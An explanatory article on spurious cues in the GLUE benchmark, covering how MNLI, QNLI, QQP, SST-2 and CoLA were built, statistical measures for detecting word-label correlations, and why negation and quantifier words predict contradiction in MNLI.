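# Negation, quantifiers, sentence length and reflexive pronouns as spurious cues in the GLUE benchmark

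## What do the GLUE tasks ask, and what counts as a shortcut?

The General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE, is a collection of nine tasks that test how well computer models handle English sentences. The tasks include determining whether one sentence follows from another and whether a line from a film review is favourable. Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released GLUE in 2018, and it soon became a prominent test for language models. In several of its datasets, simple properties of the text correlate with particular answers. For example, sentences containing "not" or "never" may have one label more often than other sentences do. A model that uses such a correlation as a shortcut can score above chance without the reasoning that the task is meant to test.

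Most language models of the time handled a single task and did badly on text from unfamiliar sources. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to favour models whose knowledge of English carried over from one task to the next. They took all the main datasets from existing work, choosing ones that the field already considered difficult. They recast some of these so that each example consists of one or two sentences and a label, and added a small hand-written diagnostic set for error analysis. To get a score, a team runs its model on the test sentences and uploads the answers to the GLUE website.

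Each task has its own metric, on a scale where 100 is perfect. If a task has two metrics, its score is their average. The overall score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores, so a task with 634 training examples counts as much as one with 393,000.

When GLUE launched, the best model scored 70.0. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's GPT then scored 72.8, Google's BERT scored 80.2, and the leading system scored 88.4 in early July 2019, above the human baseline of 87.1. Wang and colleagues proposed SuperGLUE as a harder successor because GLUE had too little room left to measure progress.

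Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, obtained GLUE's human baseline from crowd workers, who saw brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test examples per task, and the majority vote counted as the human answer. Nangia and Bowman called the result conservative because the workers were not experts. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that human baselines on benchmarks of this kind are unreliable. So when models passed the baseline in the summer of 2019, they outscored briefly trained crowd workers on an average of nine tasks, which doesn't show that they understood English better than people do.

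### Cues, shortcuts and fine-tuning

Most of the experiments on GLUE's regularities use BERT and RoBERTa. BERT, which Google published in 2018, is a neural network that learns about English by filling in hidden words in a large body of text. RoBERTa, which Facebook published in 2019, is essentially the same network trained for longer on more text.

Neither model can do a GLUE task until researchers fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on the task's labelled examples and adjusting the network until its answers agree with the labels. During fine-tuning, the model can learn any regularity that brings its answers closer to the labels, whether that regularity is a good reason for the label or a coincidence.

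The task in SST-2, one of the GLUE datasets, is to decide whether a piece of a film review is positive or negative. Suppose its training set held 100 sentences with the word "never", of which 80 were negative ("The plot never gets going") and 20 positive ("It is never dull"). The presence of "never" would then be a cue, meaning a simple property of an input that one can check without understanding the text. The link between "never" and the negative label would be a spurious correlation, because it holds in the dataset even though the correct label depends on what the reviewer thought of the film.

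Suppose further that a fine-tuned model answers "negative" whenever "never" occurs. This decision rule is a shortcut. It is right on 80 of the 100 sentences and wrong on the 20 positive ones, such as "It is never dull". In a different collection, where half the sentences with "never" were positive, the same rule would be right on only half of them.

An annotation artifact is a spurious correlation that comes from how annotators wrote or chose the examples. If annotators had made up the negative film remarks in SST-2 and had often used "never", the correlation between that word and the negative label would be an annotation artifact. SST-2's sentences actually come from published reviews, so a similar correlation there would come more from how reviewers write.

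The invented case is simpler than most real ones. The negation words, quantifiers and reflexive pronouns whose links with labels have drawn attention in GLUE all contribute to the meaning of the sentences they appear in, as "never" does.

A negation is a word or word part that denies something, such as "not", "n't", "never", "nobody", or the "un-" in "unaffordable". In an example from Wang and colleagues' description of the diagnostic set, "The cat did not sit on the mat" contradicts "The cat sat on the mat". Two negations can cancel out, so a market that is "not impossible to navigate" is possible to navigate.

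A quantifier is a word that shows how many things a statement covers, such as "all", "every", "most", "some" or "no". If all parakeets have two wings, then any one parakeet does, but this doesn't follow if only some do. "No" is also a negation word, which matters when researchers count quantifiers and negation words separately.

Reflexive pronouns end in "-self" or "-selves". They normally refer back to someone or something mentioned earlier in the same clause and have to match it, so "Mary blamed herself" is grammatical but "Mary blamed themselves" is not.

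Sentence length is the remaining cue, and it needs no grammar at all.

### Five datasets and how people made them

Five of the nine datasets bear on these cues. The sizes below are those in the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

| Dataset | Question | Labels and balance | Training / test examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | Entailment, contradiction, neutral; about a third each | 392,702 / 19,643 | Accuracy |
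| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to this question? | Yes or no; about half each | 104,743 / 5,463 | Accuracy |
| QQP | Do these two questions mean the same? | 63% no, 37% yes | 363,846 / 390,965 | Accuracy and F1 |
| SST-2 | Is this piece of a film review positive or negative? | Positive or negative; roughly balanced | 67,349 / 1,821 | Accuracy |
| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | 70.5% acceptable, 29.5% not | 8,551 / 1,063 | Matthews correlation |

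MNLI is a dataset for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took the premises from ten kinds of text, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and fiction. Only five of the ten appear in the training set, and GLUE reports accuracy separately for those five and for the others. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. For example, the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" contradicts the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way".

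This procedure guarantees classes of equal size, since every premise yields one hypothesis of each kind. But the worker knew the label before writing the sentence, so any habit in how people write false statements, such as adding "not" to a true one, becomes associated with a label. Each worker's habits could affect many examples, because 387 workers produced the corpus's 433,000 pairs, an average of more than 1,100 each. Williams and colleagues had four more workers label each development and test pair, and the majority label matched the writer's in 92.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the labels are right, but a correctly labelled contradiction can still contain wording that reveals its label.

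QNLI is built from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which annotators wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and one sentence in each paragraph contains the answer. QNLI pairs each question with single sentences from its paragraph and asks whether the sentence contains the answer. The questions and sentences already existed, so nobody wrote them to fit a label. In an invented example, the question "When did the bridge open?" would get a yes when paired with "The bridge opened in 1932" and a no when paired with "The bridge has eight lanes".

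A model could do well on such pairs by picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question, which Wang and colleagues tried to prevent. They measured the similarity between sentences numerically and kept all the cases in which the sentence most similar to the question was not the answer. They then added an equal number in which the answer was the most similar sentence but another was nearly as similar. Cues in QNLI must come from this selection or from general differences between sentences that answer questions and their neighbours. The first release had a flaw of this kind, which let models treat the task as an easier one, and Wang and colleagues replaced it.

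SST-2 comes from a collection of 10,662 film review snippets from the website Rotten Tomatoes, half positive and half negative. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) used a parser to split the snippets into 11,855 sentences and extract 215,154 phrases from them. Three people judged each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. The sentence that begins "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit" is negative, although a reviewer would use most of its content words as praise.

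GLUE keeps only the division into positive and negative. The GLUE paper describes the labels as sentence-level, but the 67,349 training items must include phrases, because they come from at most 11,855 sentences. A model fine-tuned on SST-2 therefore learns largely from fragments. The reviewers were writing for readers and the judges were reacting to finished text, so cues in SST-2 reflect how people express opinions about films and, to some extent, where the parser split the sentences.

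CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, consists of example sentences from linguistics textbooks, articles and other publications, each labeled acceptable ("They can sing") or unacceptable ("many evidence was provided"). Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected 10,657 such sentences and nearly always kept the judgment of the linguist who had published them. When five linguistics doctoral students judged 200 of the sentences, their majority vote agreed with the published label on 87%.

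Because acceptable sentences are in the majority, a model could reach about 70% accuracy by accepting everything. CoLA's metric, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), closes off that route. Let TP and TN be the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the model labels correctly, FP the number of unacceptable ones it accepts, and FN the number of acceptable ones it rejects. Then

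MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The value runs from −1 to 1. A model that accepts everything has no TN and no FN, so the numerator is zero and the score is set to zero by convention. The students' majority vote scored 0.713.

Linguists write examples to isolate a rule, often pairing an unacceptable sentence with an acceptable one that differs by a word. A word that appears in both sentences can't be used to tell which is acceptable. Topic is a likelier source of cues. The share of acceptable sentences ranges from 57% in an article on relative clauses to 84.5% in one of the syntax textbooks. If a word appears mainly in discussions of one construction, the sentences containing it will tend to be acceptable about as often as the examples in those discussions. Reflexive pronouns could be such a cue, since the rules for what a pronoun can refer to are a standard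 subject in syntax.

In QQP, or Quora Question Pairs, a model decides whether two questions from the question-and-answer website Quora are duplicates. For example, two differently worded questions about how to find the purpose of one's life are duplicates, but "What are the best resources for learning Ukrainian?" and the same question about Turkish are not. GLUE averages accuracy with F1, which combines the share of predicted duplicates that are real with the share of real duplicates that the model finds.

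The boundary between the labels is hard to describe. Nangia and Bowman could not write short instructions that matched it, and their crowd workers reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for BERT. BERT's accuracy fell to 77.8% when it had only 1,000 training examples instead of 364,000, so much of its lead came from learning this dataset's conventions from many examples.

Some of those conventions have nothing to do with meaning. Quora's first sample contained too many duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates, partly from pairs of "related questions". In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) tested whether this made the labels predictable without the text. Their classifier used only how often each question occurs in the dataset and how many other questions are paired with both. On a test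 set with equal numbers of each label, it was right 79.6% of the time, compared with 82.6% for a neural network that used the text of the questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the added questions occur only a few times each, which marks their pairs as non-duplicates.

A network that Zhang and colleagues trained only on the wording of the pairs also picked up the pattern. They gave it 517,970 pairs in which a question was matched with itself. Although all of these pairs were duplicates, the network tended to give lower scores to questions that had occurred only once in the data.

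On MNLI, the classifier without text scored 32.1%, slightly below the 35.6% from always guessing the most common label. This fits how Williams and colleagues built the corpus. Each premise comes with one hypothesis for each label, so knowing which sentences appear together doesn't help predict the label, and any cue must come from the words the workers chose.

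## How can one tell that a word or a length predicts the label?

The simplest way to look for cues is to count how often each one occurs with each label. Researchers use several measures to turn these counts into a score, which can be compared on an invented dataset of 10,000 hypotheses with three equally common labels. In this dataset, a cue occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, and 60% of those are contradictions.

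| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 200 | 200 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Without the cue | 3,133 | 3,134 | 2,733 | 9,000 |

The cue could be a word such as "not" or a length. Because length takes many values, a researcher has to choose a cut-off or sort the sentences into bands before counting. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), for example, reported what share of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral. A cut-off turns length into a yes-or-no cue, but anyone who tries many cut-offs and keeps the best will find some correlation by luck.

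### Label rates and mutual information

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used the most direct measure, the share of a cue's occurrences that have a given label:

p(label | cue) = count(cue, label) / count(cue).

In the invented dataset this label rate is 600/1,000 = 0.6 for contradiction, compared with 0.333 for hypotheses in general.

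The most extreme label rates tend to belong to rare words. If 1,000 words occur five times each and have nothing to do with the labels, about 12 of them will have the same label all five times by chance. Poliak and colleagues therefore left out words with fewer than five occurrences and ordered the rest by frequency when they studied SNLI, an older NLI dataset that crowd workers wrote in much the same way as MNLI, with photo captions as premises. Their list still includes both "opposing", which occurs five times, always in entailments, and "sleeping", which occurs 108 times and has a label rate of 0.88 for contradiction. "Sleeping" is far better evidence of a habit among the workers.

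A high threshold can instead miss common cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) lists words as give-aways if their label rate is at least 0.8. The invented cue would fall below that threshold, although it occurs in a tenth of the data.

It is safer to report the label rate together with the coverage, the share of examples that contain the cue. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports both for a task outside GLUE, in which a model chooses which of two statements supports an argument. In 64% of the dataset, only one of the two statements contained "not", and that statement was the right choice in 61% of those cases. Choosing it whenever possible and guessing otherwise would give 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing throughout. In the test set alone, however, the statement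 with "not" was right in only 52% of such cases, and the same rule would have gained less than two points. A label rate measured on training data may therefore not hold on test data.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the label rate with how common the label is overall:

PMI(cue, label) = log₂ ( p(cue, label) / (p(cue) × p(label)) ) = log₂ ( p(label | cue) / p(label) ).

A PMI of 0 means that the cue and the label occur together as often as they would by chance. With base-2 logarithms, PMI is measured in bits, and the invented cue has a PMI of log₂(0.6/0.333) = 0.85 bits with contradiction. Correcting for the label's base rate matters in an imbalanced dataset such as CoLA, where 70.5% of the sentences are acceptable. If 70% of the sentences containing a word are acceptable, the word has a high label rate but a PMI of almost 0.

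When the labels are equally common, the correction is the same for every word. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Competency Problems* that PMI then ranks words, including rare ones, in the same order as the label rate. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with rare words by adding 100 to each count before computing PMI. The invented cue's counts become 700, 300 and 300, which lowers its label rate from 0.6 to 0.54. A word with three contradictions among five occurrences also starts at 0.6 but drops to 0.34, almost exactly chance. The 100 is arbitrary, and a different choice would produce a different list.

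Local mutual information weights the comparison by how often the cue and the label occur together:

LMI(cue, label) = p(cue, label) × log₂ ( p(label | cue) / p(label) ).

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) used this measure to find phrases that are both frequent and strongly associated with a label. The invented cue scores 0.06 × 0.85 = 0.051. But very common phrases can score well even when they are only weakly associated with the label. A phrase that occurs in half of the hypotheses, 37% of them contradictions, scores 0.028, while a word that occurs in 100 hypotheses, all of them contradictions, scores only 0.016.

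*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports this problem in SNLI, where "in a" and "on the" ranked near the top for contradiction. It replaces the frequency in the formula with its logarithm, so that frequency counts for less. It also dismisses many common phrases because their label rate is below 0.5. That threshold seems too strict for a dataset with three labels, where a rate of 0.45 would be well above the 0.33 expected by chance.

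All of these measures concern one label and only the examples that contain the cue. Mutual information covers the whole table of counts:

I(cue; label) = Σ p(c, y) × log₂ ( p(c, y) / (p(c) × p(y)) ),

where c is either "present" or "absent", y runs through the labels, and the sum has one term for each combination. It is the average number of bits that one learns about the label by checking for the cue. For the invented cue the six terms add up to 0.024 bits. Not knowing which of three equally likely labels is correct amounts to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, so the cue removes about 1.5% of the uncertainty. If it occurred in 1% of the hypotheses instead of 10%, with the same label rate, it would be worth only 0.002 bits.

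Mutual information therefore depends on how many examples contain a cue as well as how strongly the cue predicts the label, so a common, weak cue can score as high as a rare, strong one. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, used it to rank word patterns in a sample of about 65,000 QQP pairs with equal numbers of each label. In 17,264 pairs, both questions had the same question word, such as "how", and 60.3% of these pairs were duplicates. Only 2,179 pairs shared a popular topic, such as New Year's resolutions, but 82.9% of them were duplicates. These figures give a mutual information of about 0.011 bits for the question words and 0.012 for the topics.

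A single number can't show whether a cue is common or strongly predictive, or which label it favours, so Friedman and colleagues report the count and the majority label's share next to each pattern. An estimate of mutual information also can't fall below zero, so even an irrelevant word will seem to carry a little information in a finite dataset.

### Statistical significance and score inflation

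None of these scores indicates whether chance could have produced the pattern. Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for that. If a cue occurs n times, a fraction p of them with a certain label, and p₀ is the fraction one would expect if the cue made no difference, then

z = (p − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n ).

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z is the number of such deviations between the observed and expected rates. For the invented cue, p − p₀ is 0.267 and the denominator is √(0.222/1,000) = 0.0149, which makes z about 17.9. If the cue occurred only five times, three of them in contradictions, the label rate would be the same, but z would be 1.3, which could easily arise by chance.

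Testing a whole vocabulary requires a stricter threshold, because some words will seem to predict the label by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested SNLI's 28,000 distinct words and divided the usual 1% significance level by that number, which gives a threshold of about z = 5. A cue with a label rate of 0.6 passes this threshold after about 77 occurrences.

The test rests on a simple model of how annotation artifacts arise. In this model, a writer draws examples at random from a dataset with two labels in which the word "amazing" occurs equally often with each. If a negative example contains "amazing", the writer discards it with probability r and draws another. Gardner and colleagues show that the share of positive labels among examples with the word then becomes 1/(2 − r). The share is 0.5 if r is 0, 0.67 if r is 0.5, and 1 if r is 1. Collecting more examples from the same writer makes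 the deviation from 0.5 easier to detect but doesn't remove it. Gardner and colleagues also argue that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a test of language understanding, but the z-statistic is useful whether or not one accepts that.

Two of the test's assumptions need care in GLUE. The first is the value of p₀, which Gardner and colleagues set to 1/3 for SNLI, where the labels are balanced. In CoLA, a p₀ of 0.5 would be misleading. A word that occurs 400 times, 70% of them in acceptable sentences, would get a z of 8, although it is no more favourable than the average word. With p₀ at 0.705, its z is −0.2. The second assumption is that the occurrences are independent. MNLI's writers each produced many pairs, so one person's fondness for a word can recur across them, and z will then overstate the evidence for a general habit.

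Even a cue with a large z may add little to a model's score. The best rule based on the invented cue is to answer "contradiction" when the cue is present and another label, say "neutral", when it is absent. This is right for 600 of the 1,000 hypotheses with the cue and 3,134 of the 9,000 without it, or 37.3% in total. Always giving the same answer is right for 33.3%, so using the cue adds four percentage points, although chance could hardly produce such a correlation.

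Two further invented cues from a dataset of the same size show how the measures come apart.

| Cue | Hypotheses with it | Share that are contradictions | PMI (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | z | Accuracy of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main example | 1,000 | 60% | 0.85 | 0.024 | 17.9 | 37.3% |
| A rare word | 5 | 100% | 1.58 | 0.0008 | 3.2 | 33.4% |
| A very common word | 5,000 | 37% | 0.15 | 0.004 | 5.5 | 36.1% |

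PMI ranks the rare word highest, although that word is nearly useless and fails the significance test. The very common word has the lowest PMI and barely passes the test, but it adds almost three points because it appears in half of the hypotheses.

The relation between significance and score can be written down exactly for three balanced labels when the cue's remaining cases split evenly. If the dataset has N examples and the cue's coverage is k, the gain in accuracy is

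gain = z × √( k / 2N ).

With z = 17.9, k = 0.1 and N = 10,000, this gives the four points of the main example. For the same z, the gain shrinks as the dataset grows. In MNLI, which has 392,702 training examples, a cue that occurs in a tenth of them reaches a z of 5 with a label rate of only 34.5%, and the best rule based on it gains less than 0.2 points. We should therefore expect a long list of significant words in datasets as large as MNLI or QQP. The length of that list is a poor measure of how far shortcuts could inflate a score, which depends on the coverage and the label rate.

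### Measures that train a model

Counting tests one cue at a time, but annotators may leave many weak cues that add up. A hypothesis-only baseline, an NLI classifier that never sees the premise, measures their combined effect. If it does better than always guessing the most common label, the hypotheses alone must contain cues to the label. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of such methods, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) note that a good score doesn't reveal which cues are responsible, and that a score at chance level doesn't prove that there are none. For example, the number of words that a hypothesis shares with its premise could be a strong cue that this baseline can't detect.

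Two later methods also train models on altered inputs, but they record the probability the model gives the correct label, not just whether its top answer is right.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, start from a gap in the definition of mutual information. If someone encrypted every sentence in SST-2, the mutual information between text and label would stay the same, because an ideal reader could break the code. For BERT the task would become far harder. V-usable information, a measure that they take over from earlier work by Xu and colleagues, counts only the information that a given family of models, V, can extract. To compute it for BERT, one proceeds as follows:

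1. Fine-tune BERT on the training set as usual. Call the result g′.
2. Fine-tune another copy of BERT on the same labels, with an empty text in place of every input. This model, g, can learn only how common each label is.
3. For each example x with correct label y in a held-out set, compare the probabilities that the two models give to y:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′(y | x) − log₂ g(y | empty text).

4. Average these values over the held-out set. The average is the V-usable information.

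Pointwise V-information (PVI) is positive if the text helped the model towards the correct label and negative if the model would have done better without the text, which can happen when an example is mislabelled.

For the invented cue, PVI matches the count-based measures if the model's only input is whether the cue is present and it learns the true label rates. For a contradiction with the cue, g′ gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and g gives it 0.333, so the PVI is 0.85 bits, the same as the PMI. For an entailment with the cue, the PVI is log₂(0.2/0.333) = −0.74 bits. The average PVI over all 10,000 hypotheses is 0.024 bits, the same as the mutual information. PVI has the advantage that its input can be anything a model can process, including whole sentences in which cues combine.

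To find which parts of the input help predict the label, Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tune BERT again on shuffled words, on the hypothesis alone, or on only the words that the premise and hypothesis share, and compare the results. In SNLI, contradictions have an average PVI of 1.31 bits with the full text, 1.22 with the words shuffled and 0.59 with only the hypothesis. Nearly half of the information BERT can extract about contradictions is therefore available without the premise.

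The approach can also separate cues that overlap. Adding "not" to a sentence makes it longer, so negation and length may carry some of the same information. To measure what negation adds, one would give the model the length alone, then the length and the negation words, and take the difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues do this for a dataset of hateful and offensive posts. A list of 50 offensive words provides 0.490 bits about the label, and it still adds 0.482 bits when the model is already given the tone of the post (positive or negative).

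Fine-tuning a new model for every word in the vocabulary would cost too much, so Ethayarajh and colleagues use a cheaper test for single words. They keep g′ as it is and take the held-out examples that have a certain label and contain a certain word. They delete the word from each example and measure how many bits the model's probability for the correct label loses on average:

average of ( log₂ g′(y | x) − log₂ g′(y | x without the word) ).

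If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.45, the loss is one bit. For contradictions in SNLI, the loss from deleting "not" is 4.9 bits, so the probability typically falls to about a thirtieth of what it was.

A drop in a model's confidence after a negation is deleted is hard to interpret, because the deletion can change the correct label. In an SNLI example from Gururangan and colleagues, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Without "not", the hypothesis no longer contradicts the premise. Confidence in "contradiction" should therefore fall even in a model that correctly uses the meaning of both sentences, as it would in a model that relies only on the word "not". The test is more informative for words whose removal leaves the correct label unchanged.

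Estimating V-usable information also requires enough data and careful training. As models overfit the training set, their V-usable information falls well before their accuracy does. PVI values from different models have correlations above 0.8 for SNLI but between 0.40 and 0.65 for CoLA, so CoLA results from a single model deserve less trust.

Rissanen Data Analysis takes a different route to a similar quantity. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, ask how briefly one could write down a dataset's labels for someone who already has the texts. A regularity that links texts to labels makes a shorter description possible. They estimate its length by imagining a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who both have the texts and identical untrained models:

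1. Alice sends the first 64 labels without any help from a model. With three possible labels, each costs log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits.
2. Both train their models on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice sends the next block of labels. By a result of Claude Shannon's, a label to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so good predictions make for a short message.
4. They repeat the training and sending until Bob has all the labels.

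The description length is the total number of bits:

L = Σ −log₂ pₛ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where pₛ is the model trained on the blocks before the one that contains example i. Perez and colleagues use nine blocks of increasing size and up to 10,000 examples per task. They train ten kinds of model at each stage and use whichever gives the shortest code for the next block, at a small extra charge for telling Bob which one it is. They repeat the whole procedure with five random seeds, since the order of the examples and the starting state of the models affect the result.

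Encoding the invented dataset's 10,000 labels without using any cue takes 15,850 bits. A model given the cue's label rates from the beginning would save 10,000 × 0.024, or 240 bits. The real saving would be smaller, because the model has to learn the rates from the early blocks.

To find out how much a class of words matters, Perez and colleagues replace every word of that class with a blank and measure the description length again. It usually grows, but so it would after the loss of any other words. They therefore make a second version of the dataset, in which they blank out the same proportion of words at random, and subtract:

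importance = L(class blanked out) − L(random words blanked out).

A positive result means that the class of words matters more than an equal number of random words. One class tested is a list of 16 logical words, including "not", "no", "all", "some" and "if", which are particularly important in MNLI. Since the list mixes negation words, quantifiers and others, the result can't be attributed to any one group. The length test replaces the whole text with the number of words and punctuation marks in it and checks whether the labels still take fewer bits to send.

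The comparison with random words is a strength, but the blanks still show where the removed words stood. In the version without logical words, a model could learn that hypotheses with a blank are often contradictions, even though it can't tell "not" from "some". The method may therefore underestimate how well a class of words predicts the label when its presence alone is the cue.

Proponents of description length and proponents of V-usable information disagree about which quantity to use. Perez and colleagues object to judging a feature only by how well fully trained models perform on held-out examples, because a feature may help most when data are scarce. Their total includes the early blocks of examples, so a cue that models learn quickly counts for more. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that description length depends on the order of the examples, which makes it unsuitable for measuring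 how difficult a dataset is. This objection matters less when comparing two versions of one dataset, as in the test with blanks, because both versions can go through the same procedure in the same order.

### From the dataset to the model

A strong result on any of these measures doesn't show that a trained model relies on the cue as a shortcut, because the label rate, PMI, mutual information and z are calculated from the data alone. A correlation between a model's answers and the cue doesn't show this either. In the invented dataset, a model that worked out every answer correctly from the meaning of the sentences would also answer "contradiction" for 600 of the 1,000 hypotheses with the cue, because that is their correct label.

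V-usable information and Rissanen Data Analysis use trained models to measure what the data offer. Perez and colleagues describe their result as a property of the dataset. BERT trained on hypotheses alone can use only what they contain, whereas a model that also sees the premise may find better evidence there. The test that deletes a word comes closest to showing that a model relies on a spurious cue, since it examines an ordinary fine-tuned model. It can show that the model's answer depends on "not", but the answer of a model that handles negation correctly would depend on it too.

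Models can also differ in how they treat the same cue. In Niven and Kao's experiments, BERT and two simpler networks learned from the same arguments, so the strongest cue word, "not", had the same label rate and coverage for all three. The examples BERT found easy contained a smaller proportion of "not" than those the simpler networks found easy. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned when to ignore "not" and look for other cues.

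To find out how a model uses a cue, one has to test it on examples where the cue predicts the wrong label, such as the 400 hypotheses in the invented dataset that contain the cue but are not contradictions. Schlegel and colleagues note that studies of cues usually follow the counts with a test set in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

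## Why do negation and quantifier words predict the label in MNLI?

A classifier that never sees MNLI's premises can still get more than half of the labels right, compared with about a third by guessing. The best-documented cues it can use are negation words, which are associated with the contradiction label. The usual explanation is that crowd workers who needed a false sentence often negated part of the premise.

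Gururangan et al. and Poliak et al. ran this hypothesis-only test independently in 2018, using very different models. Gururangan et al. used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. For MNLI, they also gave it four-letter fragments of words and left out words occurring fewer than ten times. Poliak et al. adapted InferSent, a 2017 neural network that processes words in order.

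| Accuracy (%) | Always the most common label | fastText | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, genres in the training set | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

The two programs' scores are within three points of each other. Since fastText uses almost no information about word order, most of the information must come from the workers' choice of words. Both programs do nearly as well on the five genres missing from the training set, so the workers' habits can't have depended much on the kind of text they were given. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses this kind of baseline, built from ELECTRA, a pretrained network.

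Some of this accuracy may come from knowledge of the world. Poliak and colleagues also tested a dataset in which hypotheses describe the participants in an event. Without the premise, their classifier correctly accepted that some experts "were sentient" and rejected the same statement about a campaign. MNLI may also contain hypotheses that are likely or unlikely whatever the premise, so the gain of 20 points over always guessing the most common label doesn't measure annotation artifacts alone.

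### Which words go with which label

To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by their PMI with each label, after adding 100 to every count. They listed the top five words for each label, with the share of that label's training hypotheses containing each word. The results differ among plain negation, negative quantifiers such as "no" and "nothing", and quantifiers that don't negate.

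Of the plain negation words, "never" is on MNLI's list for contradiction and occurs in 5.0% of the contradictions. "Not" isn't on the list, although it is the ordinary way to negate an English sentence. This limits how strongly it can predict the label. The fifth word on the list occurs in only about 0.1% of contradictions, fewer than 200 hypotheses. With 100 added to each count, a word that rare can't have a label rate above 60%, even if it occurs in no other class. "Not" ranks lower and is common enough that the added counts make little difference, so its label rate for contradiction can't be much above 60% either.

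*Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that 58.4% of the SNLI examples with a negation are contradictions, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. The rate was similar among the 10,000 pairs whose premise and hypothesis share the most words.

The evidence is strongest for negative quantifiers. "No" occurs in 7.6% of MNLI's contradictions, "nothing" in 1.4% and "none" in 0.1%, and all three are among the top five words. Poliak and colleagues give label rates only for SNLI. In their count, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" and 84% of the 31 occurrences of "no" were in contradictions. They put "alone" (90%) and "empty" (93%) in the same group. Neither word is grammatically negative, but a worker can use "alone" to deny that anyone else is present and "empty" to deny that anything is there.

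Other quantifiers predict different labels. "Any" is also on MNLI's list for contradiction and occurs in 4.1% of the contradictions. This is probably because of negation, since English uses "any" mostly in questions and negated sentences ("They didn't have any money"). The counts can't separate the effect of "any" from that of negation because they treat each word individually. "Some" is on the list for entailment, together with "something" (0.9%), "sometimes" (0.2%) and "various". "Many" is associated with neutral and occurs in 2.2% of the neutral hypotheses. "Most" is also associated with neutral, but Gururangan and colleagues class it as a superlative, as in "the most popular".

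"Every", "all" and "each" are on none of the lists, and neither team reports a label rate for them in MNLI. They may have a weaker correlation with some label, since a list of five words leaves out most of the vocabulary. A quantifier may also favour different labels in different datasets. In MPE, a dataset that pairs each hypothesis with four captions of one photograph, Poliak and colleagues found "Some" most often in contradictions, with a label rate of 62%, but the word occurs only 26 times, so this is weak evidence for any pattern.

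MNLI's five contradiction words appear in at most 18.2% of the contradictions, and that figure assumes no two of them ever occur together. A rule that predicts "contradiction" whenever one appears could therefore gain at most six percentage points, whereas fastText gains 18.5. The rest must come from "not" and many weaker cues, which fits Gururangan and colleagues' conclusion that the workers used a variety of strategies.

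### How the workers wrote

Negating a statement in the premise is a quick way to write a hypothesis that is definitely incorrect. In an SNLI example from Gururangan and colleagues' poster, the premise describes a man in a red cap who is painting the Golden Gate Bridge, and the worker's contradiction was "Nobody wears a cap". The worker only had to negate one detail from the premise and didn't have to think of something else the man might have been doing.

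A definitely correct hypothesis, by contrast, is easier to write if it is vague. If twelve senators did something in the premise, it must also be true that "some senators" did it. Gururangan and colleagues found that workers replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least" and specific nouns with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, workers added a plausible detail that the premise didn't settle, often a reason or purpose. This would explain why "because" occurs in 4.1% of MNLI's neutral hypotheses and is one of the words that best predict that label.

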